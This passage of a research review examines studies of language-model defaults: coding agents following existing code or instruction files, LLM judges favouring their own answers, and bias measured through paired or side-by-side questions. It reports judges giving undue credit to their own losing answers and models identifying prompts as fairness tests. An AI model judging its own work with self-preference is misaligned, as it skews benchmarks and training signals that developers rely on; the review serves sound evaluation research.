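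The study doesn't explain why the list file matters so much. It may be because that file reads and returns tasks, as the new endpoint does, while the other two files change them. The sets of 15 runs are also small, so the counts may vary by chance. When the main experiment tested the same arrangement for Sonnet's field names, with one example in the list file, Sonnet used the "alternative" in 7 runs instead of 11.

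### Written instructions against the code

The third stage tested whether an instruction could override the code. All six endpoints used one option, and the researchers asked for the other in different ways. A written rule stated the choice and gave it priority over the existing code. A code example showed the choice without any statement of priority. A run counted as a success only if it used the requested option and passed the tests. The counts are again out of 15:

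| Detail and agent | No guidance | Written rule | Code example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier, Sonnet | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Identifier, gpt-6-sol | 0 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Response shape, Sonnet | 0 | 15 | 8 | 15 |
| Response shape, gpt-6-sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total (of 60)** | **0** | **59** | **38** | **60** |

Code examples worked in 38 runs, including every run for gpt-6-sol but only 8 of 30 for Sonnet. The written rule tells the agent which option to use, unlike the prompts that made GPT-4o-mini recommend a language first. Its success therefore shows that the agent can use the other option, but not that it would choose it.

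The rule differs from the examples in two ways, since it is written in words and also states that it takes priority. The study didn't test a rule without a priority statement or an example with one, so it can't show which difference matters. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence that a rule can override existing code without such a statement. Its rules were ordinary lines in a project's *instruction file*, which an agent reads at the start of a session. For example, one line said to use `print` where the existing code used logging.

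Xu and Wu built 40 Python projects in which the file's conventions conflicted with the code's. For each of 16 kinds of convention, the file's option in some projects was the code's option in others, so an agent's general preference for one option couldn't favour the file or the code overall. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, so it had noticed the code's conventions.

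Claude Code's software presents the file as instructions that the model must follow exactly. Codex adds no such wording, yet it followed the file in 93.9% of its choices. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code priority over documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Success rates as high as 59 out of 60 probably depend on giving the agent only one rule to remember. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 25 to 35 rules at a time across several rounds of requests. To find what agents do by default, the researchers ran tasks with a rule withheld. Twelve models complied 66% to 79% of the time with the rules that the researchers classified as opposing a default. Every model did 4 to 7 percentage points worse on these rules than on the full set. The exact levels are uncertain, because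 a language model helped make 87% of the judgements, and an earlier version of the scoring agreed with people only 69% of the time.

An agent that complies with a rule might have done the same thing without it, so compliance can mislead unless the agent's default behavior is also measured. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compares instruction files from 268 real projects with the changes that agents made. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and never followed others. The study doesn't include the same projects without the instructions, so it can't show how much of the compliance the files caused.

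### Four open-source projects

Zhu and colleagues repeated parts of their experiment in four existing web projects, written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the projects' endpoints to handle errors in one of two ways, then asked the agents to write a new one. All 945 working responses that the script could classify handled errors the same way as the endpoints for the same kind of data. Changing the endpoints for other kinds of data made no difference.

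The results for response shape were less consistent. The researchers report that 85% of working responses followed the local code, but this includes 207 responses where the local code already used the agents' default shape. When the local endpoints instead put everything inside `data`, the agents followed them in 148 of 210 runs (70%).

gpt-6-sol did so in 90% of its runs and Sonnet in 51%. Sonnet's average combines 45 out of 45 in two of the projects, 9 out of 30 in the third and 0 out of 30 in the Go project. The default can therefore survive even when all the local code favours the other option. A written rule was more reliable. With the local endpoints back on the default shape, adding a rule to the project's instruction file raised the number of runs that passed the tests and used `data` from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

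### From an empty project to an existing one

An agent's strong default in an empty project may predict little about its work in an existing one. In the Flask experiment, predictions based on the defaults would have been right in one of the 360 runs where the files consistently used the opposite option. All four agents had the same defaults, so the defaults also couldn't predict differences between agents. Yet with one text identifier among the task files, Sonnet used text in 10 of 15 runs and gpt-6-sol in 1.

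An agent's defaults still matter when a project begins. If the agent writes the first endpoints, its defaults become the conventions of the existing code, and later agents may copy them.

Twist and Zhang studied agents' pull requests (proposed changes) to existing projects. Agents imported at least one library in 29.5% of the pull requests, but added a new library to the project's list of dependencies in only 1.3%. In Python, 1,914 pull requests imported an external library and 200 added a dependency. So at least 1,714 of the 1,914 (about 90%) added no dependency, presumably because the project already had the library. Similarly, 125 pull requests imported NumPy and 21 added it as a dependency.

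The 1.3% may be too low. The script found added dependencies in only nine of the 7,480 TypeScript pull requests, but it found 95 in those nine. This would make sense if the script recognised a new list of dependencies but often missed a single addition to an existing one.

The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, but this variety is weak evidence that they lack defaults. The pull requests come from 1,832 projects, and agents that always used whatever a project already had would also import many different libraries. Pull requests that set up new projects would be more informative, because the agents have little existing code to follow. Twist and Zhang report that a few such pull requests account for much of the variety among new dependencies.

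Unlike the Flask experiment, the pull-request study is observational, so it can't separate the effect of existing code from the needs of the work. Twist and Zhang also suggest that agents may avoid new dependencies because they often have trouble installing them.

The Flask experiment has the control that the pull-request study lacks, but it covers only minor style choices in one purpose-built application. Even if the six pairs were a random sample of coding choices, and the existing code had reversed the default in all six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of defaults that existing code can reverse would run from 54% to 100%.

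None of the six pairs involves a library. The same design could test for a preference for NumPy by giving an agent two versions of a project, one that calculates averages with NumPy and one that uses plain Python, and asking for another calculation. Both versions would need NumPy installed, and the tests would have to accept ordinary lists as well as NumPy arrays.

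## Judges that compare their own answers with those of others

Developers use language models as judges in benchmarks and in training, because asking a model which of two answers is better costs far less than asking a person. Sometimes one of the two answers is the judge's own. If the judge picks it, developers can't tell from the vote alone whether the judge is biased or its answer is really better.

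Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers *self-preference*. The amount they find depends on the baseline they use, and they have tried several since 2024.

### Raw votes, checkable answers and gold judges

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to choose between their own summaries of news articles and summaries by another model or a person. They had no independent measure of which summary was better, but comparing two models' judgments of the same pairs gave a partial check. The two models' scores for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 favours its own summaries 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 favours its own 60%, they can't both be right. This doesn't show which model is biased or why, because two editors with different tastes, each writing to their own taste,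 would produce the same result.

Questions with checkable answers give a firmer baseline. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others on maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong when the other model was right.

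Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed the *DBG score* in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) for tasks with no checkable answer. The score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of "gold" judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) gives the same answers. In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers 52.3% of the time. Llama, judging the same pairs, picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, which makes Qwen look slightly biased toward its own answers. But the panel picked them 54.5% of the time, so Qwen's DBG score is −2.2 points and it appears to undervalue its own answers.

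The panel only approximates human judgment. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs of answers. It gave one of the models an overall win rate of 66%, close to the annotators' 63%, because most of the disagreements cancelled out.

Small models had by far the highest DBG scores, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B at only 2.1. This difference has a simpler explanation than greater bias in small models.

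### Two kinds of error in one score

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this kind of score into two parts. Let accuracy be the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is the better one. The judge's bias, meaning its rate of votes for itself minus its accuracy, is then

bias = (1 − accuracy) × self-votes when wrong − accuracy × (1 − self-votes when right)

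Suppose the judge's answer is better on 60% of questions. The judge votes for itself on 90% of those questions and on 40% of the others. Its bias is

0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

The judge picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons, although its answer is better in 60%. It picks its own worse answer in 16% of comparisons and rejects its own better answer in 6%.

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad and flips a coin has no preference for its own, but its bias score still depends on how good its answers are. It votes for itself half the time whether or not its answer is better, so its score is 0.5 minus the fraction of the time its answers are better. That gives +0.40 if its answers are better 10% of the time and −0.40 if they are better 90% of the time.

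This could account for Qwen2.5-0.5B's score of 41.7 points. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would get that score if the panel preferred the judge's own answers about 8% of the time, which is plausible for a tiny model paired with Llama-3.1-70B.

### Another model's wrong answer as the control

To separate poor judging from self-preference, Roytburg and colleagues look at the questions where the judge's own answer lost. The judge compares its losing answer with the rival's winning one, then compares a different model's losing answer to the same question with that same winning answer. The researchers run each comparison with the answers in both orders and record the probability of a vote for the losing answer. If losing answers from several other models are available, they average the results.

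The difference between the two probabilities is the estimate of self-preference, and a paired test checks whether its average is above zero. Both comparisons use the same question and the same winning answer, so a hard question should make the judge about equally unreliable in each.

In the worked example, the judge votes for its own losing answers 40% of the time. If it also votes for other models' losing answers 35% of the time, its self-preference is 5 percentage points. The judge would then have given most of the 0.16 in undeserved credit to a losing answer from any model.

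Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the three described above, with 16 judges and nine datasets. The table shows some of their results. The first and last columns of figures come from the paper, and the middle one is calculated by subtraction.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own losing answers | Votes for others' losing answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
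| Qwen2.5-7B | Reading questions (QuALITY) | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General requests (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths problems (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

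The paper describes Qwen2.5-7B's self-preference on QuALITY as going from 30.0% to −6.5%, but the two figures measure different things. The 30.0% is a voting rate, and comparing it with zero treats a perfect judge as the baseline. The −6.5% is a difference between two voting rates, which means the model voted for its own wrong answers less often than for other models' wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-0.5B chose between answers almost at random, so its high DBG score reflected poor judging. Gemma-2-9B, however, was more than twice as likely to vote for a losing answer if it had written that answer itself.

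The control also changes which judges look worst. On programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own failed programs 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the 11 judges. But it voted for other models' failed programs only about 15.5% of the time, and the gap between those two rates was larger than for any other judge.

Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges favour their own wrong answers less when they reason at length before voting, but Roytburg and colleagues cast doubt on this remedy. When they told ordinary models to reason step by step, the results were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B's excess on multiple-choice questions fell from +10.3 points to −4.8, but Qwen2.5-14B's on maths problems rose from −2.8 to +18.4.

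### Checking the totals

The paper's abstract and introduction summarise the results differently. The main table has 54 combinations of judge and dataset, which makes it possible to check them:

| Result | Abstract | Introduction | Count from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still significant at the 5% level | 51% | 50% | 28 of 54 (52%) |
| Difference of zero or below | not given | 44% | 21 of 54 (39%) |

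The gaps are small, but the 89.6% that appears in both places is open to misreading. The abstract could be read to mean that the findings that survive the control account for 89.6% of self-preference, but according to the introduction and the conclusion, the control removes 89.6% and leaves 10.4%.

The figure matches the plain average of the percentage reductions for 50 of the 54 combinations, excluding the four for news summaries. With those four included, the average is 93.5%. In both averages, judges that favour themselves and judges that favour others partly cancel out. For example, Llama-3.2-3B's reduction on multiple-choice questions counts as 167% because its difference was well below zero. Among the 28 significant combinations, the difference averages 10 percentage points, so "about 90% explained" is a poor description of any particular judge.

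The number of significant results is less reliable than it appears. About 21 would remain significant after Holm's correction for 54 tests. Some questions also appear to have been counted several times. The table lists 1,476 losing answers for Qwen2.5-0.5B on AlpacaEval against a single rival, but Chen, Wang and colleagues used only 500 questions from that dataset. If the test treated repeated questions as independent, its p-values are too small.

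### When two wrong answers are not equally wrong

The control relies on the judge's losing answer and the substitute being about equally bad. On a maths problem, both can be wrong, but one might contain a small slip in the last line while the other makes no sense. A judge might vote for the more plausible answer regardless of who wrote it.

The problem is worse for tasks without a right answer, where "losing" means only that a gold judge preferred the rival. This probably applies to the news summaries. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The −17.8-point result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

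The control can also overstate self-preference. If a model chose option B on a multiple-choice question because of a false belief, it is likely to rely on the same belief when it judges. It will tend to vote for its own answer B over the correct answer, but not for a substitute that chose C. The model would presumably vote for B no matter who wrote it, because it is repeating its mistake.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge. They averaged the results over the maths, multiple-choice and programming tasks. Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, as expected if repeated mistakes explain part of it. But Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 points to 13.5, and the excess changed sign for three of the 11 judges, though all three had been within a point of zero.

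The paper concludes that the choice of substitutes doesn't affect the findings. That seems right for the general pattern, in which a few large models favour themselves and most judges don't, but the individual estimates vary too much to rank the judges. The check also doesn't quite match the main results. With all substitutes included, it gives Gemma-2-27B an excess of −6.8 points, while the three corresponding results in the main table are all above zero.

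Even a substitute with the same final answer can differ in style from the judge's own. If a judge prefers numbered steps and also writes them, it will favour its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers without recognising them as its own. Whether this counts as self-preference is partly a matter of definition, but it makes a leaderboard comparison equally unfair either way. Hiding which model wrote each answer would not reduce the effect, but rewriting the answers might. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, which reduced Llama-3.1-8B's DBG score from 18.7 points to 7.2.

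### Pairs of equal quality

Looking only at losing answers leaves out pairs of about equally good answers, where a judge would find it easiest to act on a bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for such pairs that needs no human gold standard.

Twenty models answered 100 requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal answers from other models, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, minus a *null rate*, which is how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

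Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a null rate of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a null rate of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others and three showed little bias either way. Some of the models were poor judges, but among the 13 that could pick a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four favoured those of others by more than 8.

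Subtracting the null rate removes the effects of answer order. Yang and colleagues argue that it also removes the effects of general tastes, such as a preference for long answers, but it does not. The null rate counts each pair twice, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders always scores once out of two. The null rate is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, whatever its reason. A judge that prefers bullet points and always writes them would still appear to favour itself.

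The method also depends on a gold panel of models. If the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini are too low for something that Claude's answers do well, pairs with equal scores are not equal in quality. Three experts sorted 1,000 closely scored answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups agreed with the panel's on 79.8% of pairs.

### One answer and eight judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, late 2026) reports self-preference in every judge tested. Eight current models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst without seeing which model wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer.

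On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The difference ranged from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average was nearly the same, 1.26, when judges were asked for a ranking without a list of criteria.

This design compares how different judges rank the same answers, so good writing does not count as self-preference. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges put them at about 4.7, in the lower half. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors' answers, but the other judges also put them near the top, at about 2.0. Its bias is therefore only 0.97 positions. However, an answer with an average rank of 2.0 can rise by only one position, so Opus showed almost as much self-preference as the measure allows.

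The study uses the other seven judges in place of the gold panel, but they have their own preferences. Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished a review by physicians, which could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its medical answers or the other judges underrate them. A model also writes the kind of answer that it scores highly so, as with the two editors, two judges with different standards would each rank their own answers higher than the other judge would.

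An evaluator could prevent a model from favouring its own answers by never letting it judge them, but it may also favour other models from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* tests for this second bias with panels in which no judge scores its own answers.

### Telling the judge whose work it is

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined whether self-preference persists when answers carry no trace of a model's writing style, and whether it matters that the judge is told the work is its own.

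In one experiment, ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as an event or a character. Although the models wrote no text of their own, a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

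Some models scored their own selections higher than other models' selections, and some scored their own lower. After the researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how generous each judge was, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

Dropping judges after seeing their scores is justified here. A judge that gives every selection about 5.5 will give 5.5 to its own even if they are poor, and the adjustment will then count the extra points as self-preference. When the researchers kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them, the average was again not significant. But the effect varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points, so some may have favoured their own selections even though the average was near zero.

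In a second experiment, the researchers showed each selection under two labels, "your own selection" and the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. The selection's true source had no significant effect. Compared with the unlabelled scores, six judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's.

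The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the models judged research proposals on a scale of 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but it lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so it doesn't make judges uniformly more generous.

These results fit the word-matching experiments by Lehr and colleagues, in which a model favored whichever identity it was given. This happened even when the alternative was Kingo, an invented model that the models could not have learned about in training.

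By contrast, when Ansari and colleagues named the author of every answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. One possible reason is that a judge can recognise its answer by name only if it knows its own name. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used without the instructions that normally identify them, readily answered questions as though they were Claude. The newer models in the medical study may know their names better, or they may have discounted answers they recognised as their own. Telling each judge which model it is before it ranks the named answers would help separate these explanations.

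## Asking a model directly which option it prefers

A researcher can name the options and ask the model to choose, instead of collecting programs or essays. The answers are easy to count but may not hold in other situations. Twist and colleagues found that models often recommended one programming language and then wrote their code in another. Even two questions about the same options can lead to different conclusions. A model may say yes when asked whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and yes again when asked about James, but it has to pick one when asked which of the two the school should hire.

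### Two groups, asked about separately and side by side

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) measured how much this change of format matters. They adapted five existing tests of social bias so they could ask every question both ways. In the main experiment, they prompted ten models with downloadable weights to reason step by step, and sampled 25 responses to each prompt.

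For the separate questions, let a be the share of yes answers about Mary and b the share about James. Mary's preference score is

a / (a + b)

For the side-by-side question, her score is the share of valid choices that went to her, averaged over the two orders of the names:

½ × (share when Mary is listed first + share when Mary is listed second)

If neither person gets any yes answers, or one order produces no valid choice, the score for that case is 0.5. The *parity gap* is one person's score minus the other's. The two scores add up to 1, so a gap of 0.5 means a split of 75% to 25%.

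Running both orders puts each name first once, just as rotation puts each item in a longer list in every position. A model that always picks the first name therefore scores 0.5, so that score can come from position bias as well as from indifference.

The two formats can give very different scores for the same opinion. Suppose a model, asked about each candidate separately, says yes to Mary in 24 of 25 samples and to James in 20. The gap, which is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, is only 0.09. If the model thinks Mary is slightly better and so picks her every time in the comparison, the gap is 1. These answers are consistent, because both candidates can be good enough for the job while one is a little better. Separate questions can also exaggerate a preference, since one yes for Mary and none for James gives a gap of 1 based on a single answer.

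These are the average sizes of the gap between men and women, or between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences about them, calculated from the published results for the ten models:

| Test | What the model decides | Asked separately | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Whether a sentence is odd | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| RedditBias | Whether a sentence is odd | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| BBQ | Who did something, when the text doesn't say | 0.02 | 0.23 |
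| DiscrimEvalGen | Who should get a benefit, such as a job | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| DecodingTrust | Who probably wrote a toxic sentence | 0.65 | 0.89 |

The side-by-side gap was significantly larger in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and test. On DiscrimEvalGen, the models chose women about 63% of the time on average. The separate questions alone would have shown almost no preference.

The formats don't always differ in this direction. When the toxic-sentence test compared Black and White people, eight of the ten models had a larger gap in the separate questions. When it compared Christians and Muslims, the models tended to attribute the sentences to Muslims in the separate questions, but most leaned towards Christians in the direct comparison.

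The formats mostly produced the same answer when the text contained enough information to settle it. The form of the question therefore matters most when the text leaves the answer open and the model would fall back on a default.

When Marcuzzi and colleagues replaced the instruction to reason with a request for an immediate answer, the average side-by-side gap on RedditBias fell from 0.72 to 0.07. They conclude that reasoning amplifies bias, but some of the fall could come from the scoring. Immediate answers were limited to five tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce), and a prompt with no readable answer scores 0.5, the same as perfect balance. GPT-OSS-120B, which normally reasons before it answers, scored within 0.03 of zero on all five tests. A count of valid answers would show whether it had become balanced or had run out of tokens before answering.

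### Letting the model decline

Marcuzzi and colleagues then added a neutral answer, "Skip" for the separate questions and "Prefer not to answer" for the comparisons. In the side-by-side version of BBQ, the ten models chose it between 80% and nearly 100% of the time. On StereoSet, none chose it more than 20% of the time.

The parity gap shifted by at least 5 percentage points in 23 of 50 side-by-side cases, although the paper describes the effect as marginal and shifts of more than 5 points as rare. On BBQ, the gap shrank by more than 5 points for nine of the ten models. On DiscrimEvalGen, Llama-3.1-70B's gap fell from 77 points to 33, while Llama 4 Scout's rose from 22 to 35.

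Even these shifts are hard to interpret because of the 0.5 rule. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B declined 99.5% of the time on BBQ. With 25 samples per prompt, that leaves about one definite answer for every eight prompts, so at least seven in eight prompts had no definite answer and scored 0.5. The gap therefore couldn't have exceeded about 0.13, even if every definite answer had followed the stereotype. The measured gap was 0.08, down from 0.24 without the neutral option. Although the gap fell by two thirds, the few definite answers may have been more one-sided than before. Pooling the definite answers and reporting their split and number would be better.

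Marcuzzi and colleagues warn against treating a high rate of neutral answers as proof of fairness, and the example supports that warning. But on these BBQ questions the neutral answer is correct, because the text doesn't say who did what. Forcing a choice removes the correct answer and shows which option the model picks without it. This is useful for finding a hidden default, but it overstates how often users would see that default in a product that lets the model decline.

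### Résumés that differ only in the name

Hiring studies use a stricter kind of pair. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which signals race or gender. The qualifications are the same, so no one has to judge which applicant is better.

Gao, Jiang and Yan applied this method to 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They built 24,024 pairs of résumés for about 6,000 real job postings. Each pair had a distinctively White name on one résumé and a distinctively Black name on the other. The models received one résumé at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

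GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both résumés in 94% of pairs. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the only model in the older generation.

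Gao and colleagues used a temperature of 0, which hides any preference that doesn't change the decision. A name may also suggest more than race, such as social class.

Asking a model to choose between two résumés can give a different result from asking it to rate each one separately. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models more often chose the applicant with a female name from a pair with matched qualifications. When the models rated the résumés individually, the ratings for male and female names were closer to equal.

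Lukk (2026) reports in *FairFund-Bench* that the format can reverse a bias. Fourteen models favoured ethnic minority claimants when rating requests for financial help one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when comparing requests side by side. The effects were small. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants on a scale of 1 to 5, and the largest ranking penalty, for Asian claimants, was 0.067 places. When the models had $10,000 to divide between requests that differed only in the name, they overwhelmingly split it equally.

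#### A test of the reversal

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage and didn't find the same reversal. In hiring, Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White-named applicants when the models rated them individually (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092), but this difference was not significant after correction for the study's 36 comparisons. In the rankings, the two groups differed by 0.008 places (interval −0.044 to 0.060). This interval rules out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one Lukk found, but the estimates for lending and triage weren't precise enough to do so.

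Unlike the models in the forced choices of Marcuzzi and colleagues, these models could rank applicants equally. They did so every time when four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties weren't a special response to race. When a model must choose one applicant, even a very weak tendency can decide every case that would otherwise be a tie.

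Ties also leave no preference to measure. To avoid them, Vohra and Ravikiran built sets of four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and position, and so that no single prompt looked like a test of bias. Being listed first raised an application's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest effect of race or gender, although the data aren't enough to establish that position has a larger effect.

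The study also contains an example of an unmatched pair. The schedule for one part of the study put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording of the rating question, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When the researchers reworded the question, one version seemed to lower the scores of Black-named applicants by 0.32 points relative to White-named ones. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01.

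Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what each request was for. In a multiple-choice question that offered "a test of fairness" as one answer, the models chose it for 74% of the sets in which race and gender didn't vary. When the models could answer in their own words, they described only 5% of those sets as tests of fairness or bias.

### Asking again with the earlier answers in view

The *B-score* uses the model's behavior in a different setting as the baseline, so it needs neither a reference answer nor an equal split. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, ask a question 30 times in fresh sessions and then 30 times in a single conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. For an answer a,

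B-score(a) = share of a in fresh sessions − share of a in the conversation

When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o chose 7 in about 70% of fresh sessions. When asked repeatedly in one conversation, it chose each digit about 10% of the time, so 7 has a B-score (the first rate minus the second) of about +0.6. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time they asked.

They wrote 36 questions on nine topics, with four types of question for each, and tested eight models from 2024. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave its most common fresh answer in each setting, and the average B-score of that answer across all eight models. For factual questions, the B-score average covers only cases where the most common answer was wrong.

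| Type of question | Example | Fresh sessions | Conversation | Average B-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Generate a random digit | 77% | 29% | +0.41 |
| Subjective | Which digit do you prefer? | 89% | 68% | +0.27 |
| Hard factual | What is the 50th decimal digit of pi? | 68% | 39% | +0.15 |
| Easy factual | Which digit is the only even prime? | almost always right | almost always right | +0.06 |

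The average for easy questions comes almost entirely from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored +0.58. Most of the other models had no wrong answers to count.

Vo and colleagues interpret a high positive score as a bias that the model can correct once it sees its earlier answers, and a negative score as a bias against an answer. A score near zero is ambiguous, because a model scores zero whether it picks heads half the time in both settings or every time in both. The score therefore has to be reported with the selection rate. GPT-4o chose Biden over Trump in every fresh session and every turn of the conversation. The researchers take the resulting zero as a sign of a genuine preference, but it could equally reflect a default too strong for repetition to change.

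The larger difficulty is that the conversation changes the task. A model that can see it has already answered 7 can choose a digit it hasn't used yet. It could produce exactly 10% of each digit without any randomness by going through them in order. The fall from 77% to 29% shows that GPT-4o can balance its answers, but not that it can draw them at random. With a subjective question, a model may take the repetition as a hint that the user wants a different answer, so some of the drop from 89% to 68% could come from the model responding to that perceived hint instead of from the removal of a bias.

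Choosing the most common answer also raises the B-score. If a model has no preference among four options, the most common of its 30 answers will still have a share of about 34% on average, by chance. With a share of 25% in a balanced conversation, that gives a B-score of +0.09. This effect is far too small to explain the result for random questions, but the smaller averages deserve more caution. Picking the top answer from one batch of fresh sessions and measuring its share in another would remove the problem.

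### Do the answers fit together?

If a model's answers came from one stable set of preferences, its answers to different questions about the same options should be compatible. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by giving six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asking what that person would pay. The study therefore measures the models' judgments about someone else's preferences, not the models' own preferences.

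Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360, and a model estimates that the traveller would pay up to $300 for A and up to $500 for B. A would then leave the traveller $80 better off and B $140, so B's price could rise by $60 before the two became equally attractive. The researchers also asked models directly how much B's price would have to change to make the traveller indifferent. A consistent model's answer should be an increase of $60.

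The researchers made 48 such comparisons for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and averaged 15 calls for each query. The number of comparisons in which the two methods disagreed significantly ranged from 20 for Qwen 3.6 27B to 42 for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also compared the direct answer for two offers with the sum of two smaller steps through a third offer. These disagreed in 6 to 66 of 96 cases, depending on the model.

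Direct answers and separate valuations disagreed much more often about the amount than about which offer was better. Across all six models, they clearly favoured opposite offers in only 19 of 288 comparisons. An application that only picks the better flight may therefore work despite inconsistencies that would make one that sets prices fail.

A model with few significant disagreements isn't necessarily consistent. Qwen had the fewest, but its answers about hotels were the furthest from any single set of values, with a typical error of 45% of the price. Its answers probably varied more between calls, which makes disagreements harder to detect. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the questions, and people also contradict themselves when they say what they would pay.

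#### One ordering or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked at choices without prices. Seven models compared every pair within lists of 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities and 50 radioactive isotopes. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings.

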